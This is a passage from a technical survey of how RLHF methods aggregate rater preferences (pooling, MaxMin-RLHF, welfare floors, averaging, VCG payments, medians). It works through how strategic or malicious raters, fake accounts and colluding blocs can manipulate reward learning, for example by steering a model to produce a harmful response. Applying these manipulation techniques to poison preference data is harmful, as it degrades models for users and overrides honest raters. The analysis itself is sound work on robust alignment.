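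A pooled model doesn't need the constant, because it only ranks responses against each other. The max-min method compares one group's reward with another's, so the constant can decide the outcome even when nobody lies. In the two-rater example, rater 1's honest choices between a and b would fit weights of (0, −1/2) just as well as the true weights (1, 0), since both put b ahead by 1/4. The method chooses b with the first weights and a with the true ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming enough data on other responses to recover the weights exactly, and by assigning zero utility to a response whose two numbers are both zero.

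Chakraborty and colleagues' steps for MaxMin-RLHF don't include a rule for setting the reward models' zero point, so each model's additive constant depends on incidental details of training. Wang and colleagues warn that if one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, the policy will depend largely on that model.

### Where to put zero

Developers can normalise the rewards, meaning that they put all the groups' scores on a common scale. Wang and colleagues list several ways to do this. One is to subtract each group's lowest score, so that its worst response gets 0. Another is to subtract the group's average and divide by the standard deviation. They themselves use

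$$r(y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[ e^{r(y')/\beta} \right]$$

The subtracted term is the highest value of reward minus drift penalty that any policy could achieve for that group. A group's score therefore measures how far the policy falls short of the group's own ideal. When β is small, this is close to giving the group's best response a score of 0.

Each choice of zero point rewards a different lie. Suppose the ninety honestly pick A over B 90% of the time, and the bloc's members honestly pick B 90% of the time. They could also pretend to a weaker preference, by picking B only 60% of the time, or to a stronger one, by picking it 99% of the time. With only these two responses and a very small β, the policy produces B this often:

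| Scale | Honest bloc (90%) | Bloc feigns a weak preference (60%) | Bloc feigns a strong preference (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response at 0 | 50% | 84% | 32% |
| Best response at 0 | 50% | 16% | 68% |
| Worst at 0 and best at 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the worst response is scored 0, scores measure gains. A group that seems to gain little from its favourite response stays worst off for longer, so a group benefits from understating how strong its preferences are. If the best response is scored 0 instead, scores measure losses, and a group benefits from exaggerating its preferences.

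Fixing both ends of the scale removes the benefit of either lie and, in this case, so does dividing by the standard deviation. But with either method, an honest minority with intense preferences gets no more than a minority that hardly cares.

Adding a third response brings the problem back. Suppose everyone scores response C at 0. The bloc scores B at 1 and A at 0.8, while the ninety score A at 1 and B at 0.5. With honest raters, the policy produces B 29% of the time and A otherwise, and both groups have a utility of 0.86. If the bloc labels A as no better than C, B's share rises to 67%, which raises the bloc's true utility to 0.93 and lowers the ninety's to 0.67. The 11 liars in the Borda example used the same trick, ranking a rival response at the bottom, and no choice of scale prevents it.

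### False clusters

A malicious bloc gains more from the max-min method than a strategic bloc does. Suppose the ten raters in the bloc want C, a harmful response that the other ninety reject. A pooled model with a small β almost never produces C. If the bloc has its own group and each group's scores run from 0 to 1, the max-min policy produces C half the time.

The penalty for drifting from the original model may limit the damage. If the original model produced C once in a million answers and otherwise A, the policy produces C about 2% of the time with β at 0.1, but the bloc gets its full half with β at 0.05. The penalty also limits an honest minority that wants something the original model rarely produced.

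The bloc needs its own reward model to get this power, and coordination makes that easy. Suppose the developer allows two groups. Of the 90 honest raters, 60 pick A over B 60% of the time, 30 pick B over A 60% of the time, and all 90 reject C in 95% of comparisons. The 10 malicious raters always choose C and pick between A and B at random. If every rater judges one pair of each type, splitting off the bloc improves the fit to the choices (the log-likelihood) by about 23.5, while the best split that separates the two honest groups improves it by only 7.0. The algorithm will therefore probably give the bloc its own reward model and merge everyone else. The bloc would then get C half the time, and the 30 honest raters would lose the protection the method would otherwise have given them.

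One person with ten accounts can also create a false group. Adding more accounts to that group doesn't increase the attacker's influence, and neither does adding a second false group with the same demand, but adding false groups with different demands does. If the developer allows five groups and an attacker creates four of them, each demanding a different response, the policy produces what the honest raters want only 20% of the time.

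An attacker can also take over a real minority's group. Accounts that agree with the minority on most pairs will be placed in its group, where the reward model pools all its members' labels. Eleven such accounts would be about a tenth of the full rater pool, but they outnumber ten honest members of the group and can reverse its position on the one issue the attacker cares about.

### Minimum sizes and fixed groups

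A developer could refuse to give small clusters their own reward model. A minimum of 15% would stop the bloc of ten, but it would also leave out an honest minority of ten, and it wouldn't stop a person who can open 16 accounts alongside ninety honest raters. It also makes influence jump at the threshold. In a population of 100, a bloc of 14 stays in a larger group, whose other members may outvote it, while a bloc of 15 can get half the answers, so recruiting or inventing one more member becomes extremely valuable. A minimum size is most useful when the developer has verified that each account belongs to a different person, and even then it only sets the number of people an attack requires.

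Another option is to define the groups before collecting labels. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this with a technique adapted from one that others had applied to image classifiers. They add the rater's group to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently, and train the policy directly without a reward model. They aim to minimise the highest training loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the policy predicts that group's choices. Groups with higher accumulated losses get exponentially more weight, and a correction for the amount of data in each group keeps small groups from being disadvantaged.

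Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a model with two billion parameters. It reduced the worst group's loss and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries, mainly by giving more weight to the two groups that the model had predicted least accurately at the start. They caution that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances the two. They find no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

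With fixed groups, raters can't create a new group by labelling in an unusual way, but they can still lie about which group they belong to unless someone verifies their membership. Using loss to measure who is worst off also creates a new weakness. If a bloc controls a group and labels at random, no policy can predict its choices better than a coin toss, so the group's loss is at least ln 2 (about 0.69). The untrained policy already has exactly this loss for every group, so the worst group's loss can never improve, and by this objective no training is better than leaving the model untrained. The developer could instead measure how far each group's loss exceeds the lowest loss achievable for that group, but would first have to estimate that minimum. The trade-off setting also helps, because it keeps some weight on the average.

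Research on minority preferences still often assumes fixed groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which traces the neglect of minorities to the averaging step in reward learning, also assumes fixed clusters and uses controlled preference data.

### Welfare floors and the price of protection

Max-min training keeps working for the worst-off group even when that group is doing reasonably well. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more limited form of protection, harm-bounded alignment. The developer maximises average welfare but requires that no rater's welfare fall below a floor:

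$$\max_{\pi} \sum_n w_n U_n(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n(\pi) \geq b_n \text{ for every rater } n$$

Here w_n is rater n's ordinary weight, U_n is the rater's welfare and b_n is the floor. The method applies to models that choose between two options per query, and it measures welfare relative to choosing at random, which has a welfare of zero. This measure depends only on reward differences, so the unknown constant cancels out. A max-min policy is the special case in which the developer sets every floor to the highest level that all raters can reach at the same time.

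Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best policy under these floors also maximises a weighted average without floors, in which each rater has the weight

$$w_n + \eta_n$$

The extra weight η_n is zero for raters above their floor and can be positive only for raters exactly at it, whose floor is binding. It equals the amount by which average welfare falls for each unit the developer raises that rater's floor. A developer can therefore read outsized influence directly from η_n.

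In the fixed case, suppose every query is a choice between A and B, and everyone prefers their own side by 1. Without a floor, the model always picks A. With a floor of zero for the bloc, the model can pick A only half the time. The bloc's combined weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9, matching that of the other ninety, and average welfare falls from 0.4 to zero, leaving nobody better off than with a coin toss.

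Protecting the worst-off group lowers average welfare much less when the groups care about different things. Suppose only 40% of queries are about A and B. On the rest, the ninety prefer D to E by 0.2, while the bloc prefers E by 1. The model can still pick A every time and meet the bloc's floor by picking E on 83% of the other queries. The bloc's weight rises only to 0.18, and average welfare falls by 22%.

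A floor of zero also removes one reason to exaggerate. If a rater multiplies all their reward differences by ten, the sign of their total stays the same, so the floor binds in the same cases. Exaggerating can still benefit the rater by shifting the average that the developer maximises.

A bloc can also hide how much it benefits from the model. Suppose its members agree with the majority on 60% of queries and disagree on 40%, and care equally about all of them. Following the majority leaves them better off overall, so they need no protection. But if they label the 60% at random, their reported welfare counts only the disagreements, and the model must choose at random on the disputed queries to bring that welfare back to zero. The bloc then gets the answers it wants on half of the disputed queries and loses nothing on the rest, because the majority still wants the same answers there.

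A malicious rater can be even more effective by reporting the exact opposite of the average preference on every query. According to these reports, the rater loses whenever the average rater gains. With a floor of zero, this one rater can hold average welfare at zero, regardless of how many others there are. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a looser floor, under which raters may lose up to 5% of the most they could gain, and the same attack then limits average welfare to 5% of its maximum. The attacker needs to know roughly what other raters want. A rater who sincerely held the opposite preferences would have the same effect.

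Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the floors on the 2,387 annotators whose chatbot preferences they had used to study pooling. Without floors, even the policy with the highest average welfare left some annotators worse off than random choice. Adding floors kept everyone at or above the required level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A few annotators with binding floors caused most of this drop. Removing any one of them from the data would have benefited everyone else.

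These raters were not known to be lying, and a developer can't tell whether raters are honest from how much they harm the others. That harm is also hard to measure. When the researchers estimated it for each rater from two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. A developer who removed the raters who seemed most harmful as suspects would sometimes pick the wrong people, and would often remove the minority that the floors were meant to protect.

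Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a limit on how much each rater can lower the welfare of others. For each rater, the average welfare of all the others must stay within a set distance of a reference level. Raters who trigger this limit get less weight, which would reduce the malicious contrarian's influence. But if the reference level is the highest achievable welfare and the permitted distance is small, no policy can satisfy both this limit and the contrarian's floor.

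## Averaging a separate reward model for each rater

The developer fits a reward model to each rater and chooses the policy with the highest average reward. Unlike the max-min method, this takes into account how many raters a group has, so ten raters can outweigh ninety only if they care more. Averaging recovers the strength of preference that pooling loses, but it also gives raters a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

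### A cautious average

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, developed a method of this kind for data that record who made each comparison. They mainly study the geometric mean of the raters' rewards, but they also analyse the ordinary average, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call that version Pessimistic Social Welfare. It describes each response y by a list of numbers, its features φ(y), and assumes that rater i's reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ_i. The developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's choices and draws a confidence set C_i around the estimate, containing all the weights that the data leave plausible. The chosen policy is the one whose average reward is highest when every rater's weights take their least favourable plausible values:

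$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\theta_i \in C_i} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \theta_i \cdot \phi(y) \right]$$

The method chooses the response with the highest worst-case average reward. If one response has an estimated average reward of 0.6, give or take 0.3, and another has 0.5, give or take 0.05, the method chooses the second, because its worst case is 0.45 rather than 0.3. This caution protects against errors from limited data. It does little against a rater who lies on many comparisons, because the method then becomes confident in that rater's false weights.

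A single rater may supply too few comparisons to estimate many weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore assume that all raters' weights are combinations of a few shared patterns, which the method learns from everyone's data together. With n comparisons per rater, d features and r shared patterns, the size of the confidence sets is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left( r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{k} + \log\frac{k}{\delta} \right)}$$

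where δ is the accepted chance of error. The middle term, the cost of learning the patterns, shrinks as the number of raters grows. In a simulation with 24 raters in three clusters, the geometric-mean version came closer to the best policy than either separate fits or a pooled one, whether the raters made 150 comparisons or 3,000. The clusters were equal in size, so the simulation did not test a small minority, and Zhong and colleagues state that they assume raters are not strategic.

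Averaging removes one difficulty of the max-min method. Adding a constant to one rater's rewards shifts every policy's average by the same amount, so each rater's zero point no longer matters. The scale of each rater's rewards still matters, and the method infers it from how consistently the rater chooses. If two raters care equally, the one who answers more carefully gets larger weights and more influence.

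Whether averaging protects an honest minority depends on how strongly its members feel. In the earlier example, ninety raters mildly preferred A and ten strongly preferred B. Averaging correctly ranks B first, which the pooled model failed to do. But if every rater prefers their own option by 1, A has the higher average, and without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy never produces B. Averaging also doesn't favour compromises. Zhong and colleagues describe two equal groups, one of which values three responses at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other at 0, 1/2 and 1. All three responses have the same average, whereas the geometric mean and the max-min rule both choose the middle one.

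### A false dislike changes the chosen response

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two raters and two responses to show that the method is not strategyproof. The responses have the same features as in their max-min example, (1/2, 1/2) for a and (3/4, 0) for b. Rater 1 again has weights (1, 0), but rater 2 now has weights (0, 1) and so cares only about the second feature.

| | Response a | Response b |
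|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Rater 1's utility as falsely reported | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average after the lie | 1/4 | 3/8 |

With honest reports, the method chooses a. If rater 1 again labels according to weights of (1, −1), the method chooses b. Rater 1's utility then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, rater 2's falls to 0, and true social welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The same lie raised social welfare in the max-min example, but it can't here because the policy chosen under honest reports already has the highest average utility.

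### How one rater can outweigh ninety-nine

A second example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows how large the loss can be. Suppose there are 100 raters and three features, and the developer allows weight vectors with a length of at most 1. Rater 1 has weights (0, 1, 0), and each of the other 99 has weights (1/99, 0, 0). Response a has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0), and response b has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). No rater cares about the third feature, on which b scores highly.

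| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true utility | 0 | 0.01 |
| Other 99 raters' combined utility | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Total if everyone is honest | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Rater 1's utility as falsely reported | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Total after the lie | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

Rater 1 reports weights of (0, 0, 1), claiming to care only about the third feature. Response b then wins by 0.00005. Rater 1 gains 0.01, and 99% of the true welfare is lost. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the loss as nearly the greatest utility their limits allow, but that figure is the total over all raters. They define social welfare as an average, which makes the absolute loss a hundredth as large but leaves the proportion the same.

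The example depends on each honest rater using only about 1% of the strength the developer allows, so that one rater at the limit has as much influence as the other 99 combined. If honest raters typically used half the allowed strength, a liar could have at most twice the influence of one of them.

By the same calculation, if all 100 raters have a true preference of strength 1 and a bloc of ten wants B, each member of the bloc must claim a preference of just over 9 to win. Under Bradley-Terry, they would then pick B 99.99% of the time instead of 73%. That is easy to fake, because a rater who picks B in 20 comparisons out of 20 has no finite best-fitting preference, and only the developer's limit stops the estimate from growing. A limit of 10 would let the bloc win. A limit of 5 would prevent that, but it would also let the majority outvote ten honest raters who really did care ten times as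 much as everyone else.

### Giving every rater the same total strength

A developer could go further and rescale every report to the same length. In the three-feature example, this multiplies the weights of the 99 honest raters by 99. Response a then wins by about 99 to 1, and it would take 50 liars to make b win.

Rescaling does not stop the two-rater lie, because the lie works by changing the direction of rater 1's weights and rescaling corrects only their length. Shrinking rater 1's false weights of (1, −1) to a length of 1 gives about (0.71, −0.71), which scores a at 0 and b at 0.53. Rater 2 scores a at 0.5 and b at 0, so b still wins.

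Larger groups can do the same. Suppose A and B differ by 1 on a single feature. Ninety honest raters care about many things and each put a weight of 0.1 on this feature, in favour of A. Ten others each put a weight of 0.2 on it, in favour of B. A leads by 9 to 2. If the ten put all their weight on this feature, B wins by 10 to 9. They then lose their influence on every other feature, which limits how often a strategic bloc would want to do this, but a malicious bloc that cares about only one behaviour loses nothing it cares about.

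Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, reach a similar result for other scales. They require each group's rewards to be non-negative and either to sum to 1 or to have a maximum of 1. They prove that if a group's rewards are not all equal and the lowest is above zero, the group can always gain by understating its reward for its least favourite response, whatever the others report. With a maximum of 1, for example, a group that values B at 1 and A at 0.6 can report A at 0, which raises B's reported lead over A from 0.4 to 1. When the lowest reward is already zero, the group can still gain by misreporting if a further condition holds, which Sun and colleagues consider very likely.

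### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

No choice of scale can remove every profitable lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that voting has the same problem. Suppose voters may rank the candidates in any order, the rule always picks one winner, and at least three candidates can win. Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategyproof rules are then dictatorships, which always elect one particular voter's favourite.

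Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof lottery must be a mixture, with probabilities set in advance, of rules that consult a single voter and rules, called duples, that only ever choose between two particular candidates. Electing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter is one such mixture, and it is strategyproof for the same reason as the lottery that a pooled model resembles.

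Kleine Buening and colleagues use both theorems to prove that a strategyproof RLHF method with k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible social welfare. They treat each voter as a rater and each candidate as a response. A rater's reward is 1 for their favourite response, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest. Any strategyproof RLHF method applied to these rewards is also a strategyproof voting rule, because if a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, the corresponding rater could gain by labelling according to the matching false rewards.

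Suppose the method involves no chance and there are 100 raters. If only two responses can ever win, everyone might rank those two last, and welfare would be close to zero. If three or more can win, the method must be a dictatorship. The dictator's favourite might be the last choice of the other 99 raters, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then produces a total utility of 1, when the dictator's second choice would have produced nearly 100.

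Suppose a lottery chooses a response for 100 raters. Each rater has a favourite that is almost worthless to everyone else, and all 100 share a second choice that gives each of them nearly 1. The second choice is by far the best response, but a lottery that draws a rater and picks their favourite satisfies only that rater. Duples don't help, because many responses could have been the shared second choice, and a mixture of duples must give at least one of them a very small probability.

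This proof assumes that any rule that consults a single rater picks that rater's favourite, but the lottery theorem also allows rules that don't. For example, a rule could draw a rater and toss a coin between their top two responses, which would produce the shared second choice half the time. The bound still holds, but proving it takes an example in which each rater ranks many favourites of their own above the shared response. A strategyproof rule can't systematically favour lower-ranked responses over higher-ranked ones, so the chance of choosing the shared response shrinks as the number of favourites above it grows.

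### What the worst case means for real raters

A strategyproof method can achieve much more than 1/k of the optimal welfare. In the fixed case, where ninety raters want A and ten want B, drawing a rater at random produces A 90% of the time. With a utility of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, social welfare is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 91% of the 0.9 that always producing A would give. With 900 raters who want A and 100 who want B, the figure is still 91%, while the 1/k bound is only 0.1%.

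The worst case arises only when raters find each other's favourites almost worthless. If a typical favourite were worth 0.6 to everyone else and the best compromise were worth 0.9 to everyone, a random draw would achieve about two-thirds of the best welfare. Real disagreements about tone or length are probably closer to this example. The loss could be much larger on a question where each faction rejects the others' preferred answers but all could accept a neutral one.

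The lottery result also needs a large number of possible responses. If there are only five and no utility is negative, choosing one at random always achieves at least a fifth of the best possible welfare, however many raters there are. This guarantee is weak for a chatbot, which has a huge number of possible responses. With only two responses, the theorem doesn't apply, which is why pooling could be strategyproof when raters chose between pairs without noise. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that noisy raters cause only a small departure from that strategyproof rule if they have clear preferences on every query. The departure shrinks exponentially as their preferences get stronger.

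More data can't remove the bound, because it holds even if the developer knows every reported reward exactly. But the bound applies only to methods that rule out every profitable lie for every possible set of preferences. A developer can instead accept small gains from lying, or restrict the kinds of preferences and responses enough for a median to work. Charging raters money can also change what they gain from a lie.

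### Charging raters for what their reports cost others

The standard payment rule is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported utility and charges each person for the loss that their report imposes on everyone else. Writing $r_j(\pi)$ for the utility that rater j reports for policy π, rater i pays

$$p_i = \max_{\pi} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(\pi) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(\hat{\pi})$$

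The first term is the most the other raters could have had if rater i had not taken part. The second is what they get from the chosen policy. Applied to the two-rater example, the rule makes the lie unprofitable:

| | Rater 1 is honest | Rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | a | b |
| Rater 1's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rater 1's payment | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rater 1's utility after payment | 1/2 | 1/4 |

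After the payment, rater 1 ends up with their own true utility plus the others' reported utility, minus an amount that rater 1 can't influence. Rater 1 therefore wants the policy that maximizes the sum of those two utilities, and the mechanism chooses that policy if rater 1 is honest. In the three-feature example, the liar would pay 0.9999 to gain 0.01.

Honest raters pay too. When both raters tell the truth, rater 2 owes 1/4, because without rater 2 the method would have chosen b and rater 1 would have received 3/4 instead of 1/2.

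### Payment schemes for language models

Sun and colleagues adapt this rule to groups, such as the departments of a company, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. Their version includes the penalty for drifting from the original model in the total, and they prove that each group does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly. If the developer's copy of each reward model is off by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences.

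They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023, with two groups that disagreed over, for example, whether answers should be harmless or funny. Without payments, a group gained by exaggerating its size or its differences from the other group. With payments, honesty gave the best result in every case they report, though they tested only those two kinds of lie. To save computing time, they chose the best model from a fixed set of blends instead of training a new one for each report.

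Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group, to determine what the others would have received without it. Sun and colleagues suggest using saved versions from the main training run instead, which avoids the extra runs but weakens the guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the developer may then owe money to some groups. The payment method doesn't extend to MaxMin-RLHF, because its objective is not a sum of the groups' utilities.

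In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to individual raters, who report how strongly they favour each answer as a percentage. To show why a charge might be necessary, they use a rule that gives each answer the lowest percentage any rater assigned to it and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If one rater favours the first answer by 60 to 40 and all the others favour the second by 80 to 20, the rule gives the first answer 33%. The lone rater can raise this to their preferred 60% by claiming about 87%, however many other raters there are.

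Park and colleagues prove that a charge on raters makes honesty optimal under rules that choose the collective answer with the smallest total distance from the raters' opinions. They assume raters care about the collective answer to each question, but a strategic rater may care more about what the trained model does. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that an AI company could deduct it from what it pays raters.

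In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) apply payments to each reply instead of to training, letting advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's answers. Standard VCG payments guarantee honesty only if the system finds the best possible reply, which is impractical when a model could write any text. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, instead generates a limited number of candidate replies and picks one at random, favouring those that the advertisers value and that the original model would be likely to write. Its payments make honesty the best strategy for advertisers even with few candidates. In 1,250 test runs, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the ideal mixture of replies.

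MOSAIC also shows that a payment scheme can harm people outside it. Advertisers who stay out can end up worse off because the others may push the replies against their interests. Users don't bid, and only the penalty for departing from the original model protects them.

These schemes need numerical reports, but raters usually only compare pairs. For resource allocation, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate each person's costs from pairwise choices under the Bradley-Terry model and base VCG payments on the estimates. Their test case is household electricity use. The most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. They assume that the planner already knows how noisy each person's choices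 are. Otherwise, the planner would mistake a careful person for one with more money at stake.

### Poor minorities and rich saboteurs

Payments measure how much raters care by how much they will pay, which is a poor measure when some have little money. Suppose A is worth $0.50 to each of ninety raters, and B is worth $5 to each of ten others. If the developer charges the ten as one group, as in the scheme by Sun and colleagues, B wins by $50 to $45 and the ten owe $45, or $4.50 each. If they have only $2 each, they can't afford to report their true preference. They can offer at most $20, so A wins.

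The developer could give raters money to spend. Sun and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the only way to change the payments without giving raters a reason to lie is to add an amount that doesn't depend on the rater's own report, such as a fixed grant. Giving raters equal budgets of credits that they can't spend elsewhere would remove differences in wealth, but raters would then have no reason to save credits. The argument for honesty depends on raters wanting to keep what they don't spend.

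A malicious rater with plenty of money can pay to make the model produce a harmful response. If 99 other raters would each lose $1 from that response, the attacker can get it by paying $99. The charge is proportional to the harm to other raters, but it doesn't include harm to anyone else. Under the standard rule, the victims don't receive the money.

Blocs can avoid the charge. Suppose ninety raters prefer A by 1, and a bloc of ten prefer B by 1 but each claim to prefer it by 11. B wins by 110 to 90. If any one member dropped out, B would still win by 99 to 90, so no single report changes the outcome and nobody in the bloc pays. Social welfare falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Without a limit on the size of claims, one attacker with two accounts could do the same by claiming to prefer B by 100 from each.

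A limit of 5 on each claim would stop this bloc, just as it would without payments. Charging the bloc as a single group would also stop it, because its members would together owe 90 for a gain worth only 10. But the developer would first have to discover that they were acting together.

Hao and Duan (2026) argue in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that settling a payment with every phone user for every query is expensive, and they prefer to weight raters by their past accuracy. Grants to poorer raters would add to the expense. If each account received a fixed sum, the developer would also have to verify that each recipient was a different person, because someone could otherwise open ten accounts and collect ten grants.

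## Taking the median of the raters' reward models

A developer can remove most of the raters' reason to exaggerate, without charging anyone, by taking the median of their reward models instead of the average. Exaggerating a preference always shifts the average, but it shifts the median only if the rater's report crosses from one side of the median to the other. However, the median doesn't reflect how much raters care, so a majority with almost nothing at stake overrides a minority with a lot at stake.

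### Why a median is strategyproof on a line

Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 900 words, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. The average is 380 words. The rater who wants 400 can report 500, which raises the average to 400. The median is 300, and the same rater can't raise it, because any report above 300 leaves it unchanged. A report below 300 would lower the median, moving it further from what the rater wants.

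The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that no rater can gain by misreporting, however many raters there are, as long as each has one ideal point and likes the result less the further it moves from that point in either direction. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that this also holds for groups. For example, the raters who want 400 and 900 words gain nothing by both reporting 2,000.

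With an even number of raters, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports lets a rater gain by misreporting. If two raters have ideals of 0 and 1, honest reports give 0.5, but the first rater can report −1 and get 0. Moulin's remedy was to add an odd number of fictitious raters, whose reports the developer fixes in advance. With 100 raters, one fictitious rater is enough to make the median a single report.

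Compromises between an average and a median don't remove the incentive to lie. If the developer drops the longest and shortest of the five lengths and averages the rest, the result is 300, and the rater who wants 400 can make it 400 by reporting 700. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) found in theory and in experiments that people keep exaggerating at all but the most extreme levels of trimming. People do seem to lie less under a median than under an average. In a laboratory study, *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2015), participants misreported more when an authority fitted a line to their reports by least squares, which works like an average, than when it used a method based on medians.

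### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Raters who compare responses don't report an ideal point, and a reward model has many dimensions. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to this setting in a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. Rater i's reward is again a weighted sum of a response's features φ(y), with weights θ_i. The method has four steps:

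1. Fit weights to each rater's comparisons separately.
2. Draw a confidence set C_i around each rater's estimate, as in the averaging method.
3. Pick one list of weights from each confidence set and take the median separately for each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives all the plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the plausible median that is least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

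In symbols, the chosen policy is

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\theta_i \in C_i} \; \mathrm{med}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \phi(y) \right]$$

This method is the cautious average from the previous section with a median in place of the average. Suppose three raters' weights on formality and detail are (1, −0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (−2, 0.4). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so the policy makes its answers formal and detailed. The averages are about −0.17 and 0.27, so averaging would make the answers informal. The third rater dislikes formality strongly enough to make its average weight negative, but the strength of that dislike doesn't affect the median.

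The caution matters when data are scarce. If the median weight on formality could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, making answers either more or less formal might do harm, so the method leaves formality at zero.

### Why honesty works when features are independent

The proof that raters should be honest assumes that policies can set each feature independently. If formality and detail each range from −1 to 1, then for every combination of the two, there must be a policy that achieves it. The achievable combinations therefore fill a rectangle, or a hyperrectangle if there are more features. The best policy for a given list of weights then depends only on their signs. It sets features with positive weights to their maximum and features with negative weights to their minimum.

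Each feature therefore becomes a yes-or-no vote. If a rater who likes formality reports honestly and the median is positive, they already have what they want. If the median is negative, claiming to like formality ten times as much doesn't change it, and claiming to dislike formality can't help. With exact knowledge of the raters' weights, the method is strategyproof. The 1/k bound on strategyproof methods doesn't apply because its proof uses responses whose features can't vary independently.

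Real responses often involve trade-offs, such as between being short and being complete. In the earlier examples, response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0), so a policy can get more of the first feature only by giving up some of the second. Suppose three raters have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1).

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true utility | 0.70 | 0.75 |
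| Score under the honest median, (0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Score under the median after the lie, (0.6, 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Rater 1 prefers b, but a wins under the median if everyone reports honestly. By claiming not to care about the second feature, rater 1 lowers that feature's median weight from 0.4 to 0, so b wins. The example assumes that the developer knows every reported weight exactly, so more data wouldn't prevent the lie.

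The method also leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. With that penalty, a larger median weight would move the policy further from the original model, so a rater close to the median could gain by exaggerating.

### How much data the guarantees need

Even with independent features, noisy choices create a small incentive to exaggerate. A rater with a weight of 0.1 on formality picks the more formal of two responses only 52.5% of the time if they differ by 1 on that feature and match on the rest. In 20 such comparisons, there is about a one-in-three chance that the rater picks the less formal response more often, which gives the estimated weight the wrong sign. A rater who exaggerates avoids this risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most

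$$\text{const} \cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

for k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater. The number κ_i measures coverage, meaning how well rater i's comparisons reveal the weights that matter for any policy the developer might choose. If the pairs a rater sees differ by only 0.1 on some feature instead of 1, the rater needs about 100 times as many comparisons to pin down that weight equally well. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually require good coverage of only the best policy. Here the comparisons have to cover every policy, because a lie could steer the method towards any of them.

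Raters can't change κ_i through their labels, but they can if they choose which pairs to compare.

The other guarantee concerns social welfare. If all raters are honest, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\text{const} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} \; + \; \text{const} \cdot k \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}} \cdot \kappa^*$$

where κ* measures how well the raters' data cover the best policy. The first term is supposed to capture the difference between the median and the average, and the second is the cost of estimating each rater's weights from limited data. With 10 features and 100 raters, and leaving aside constants, logarithms and coverage, the amounts that depend on n are:

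| Comparisons per rater | Limit on the gain from lying, √(d/n) | Estimation term in the welfare loss, k√(d/n) |
|---|---|---|
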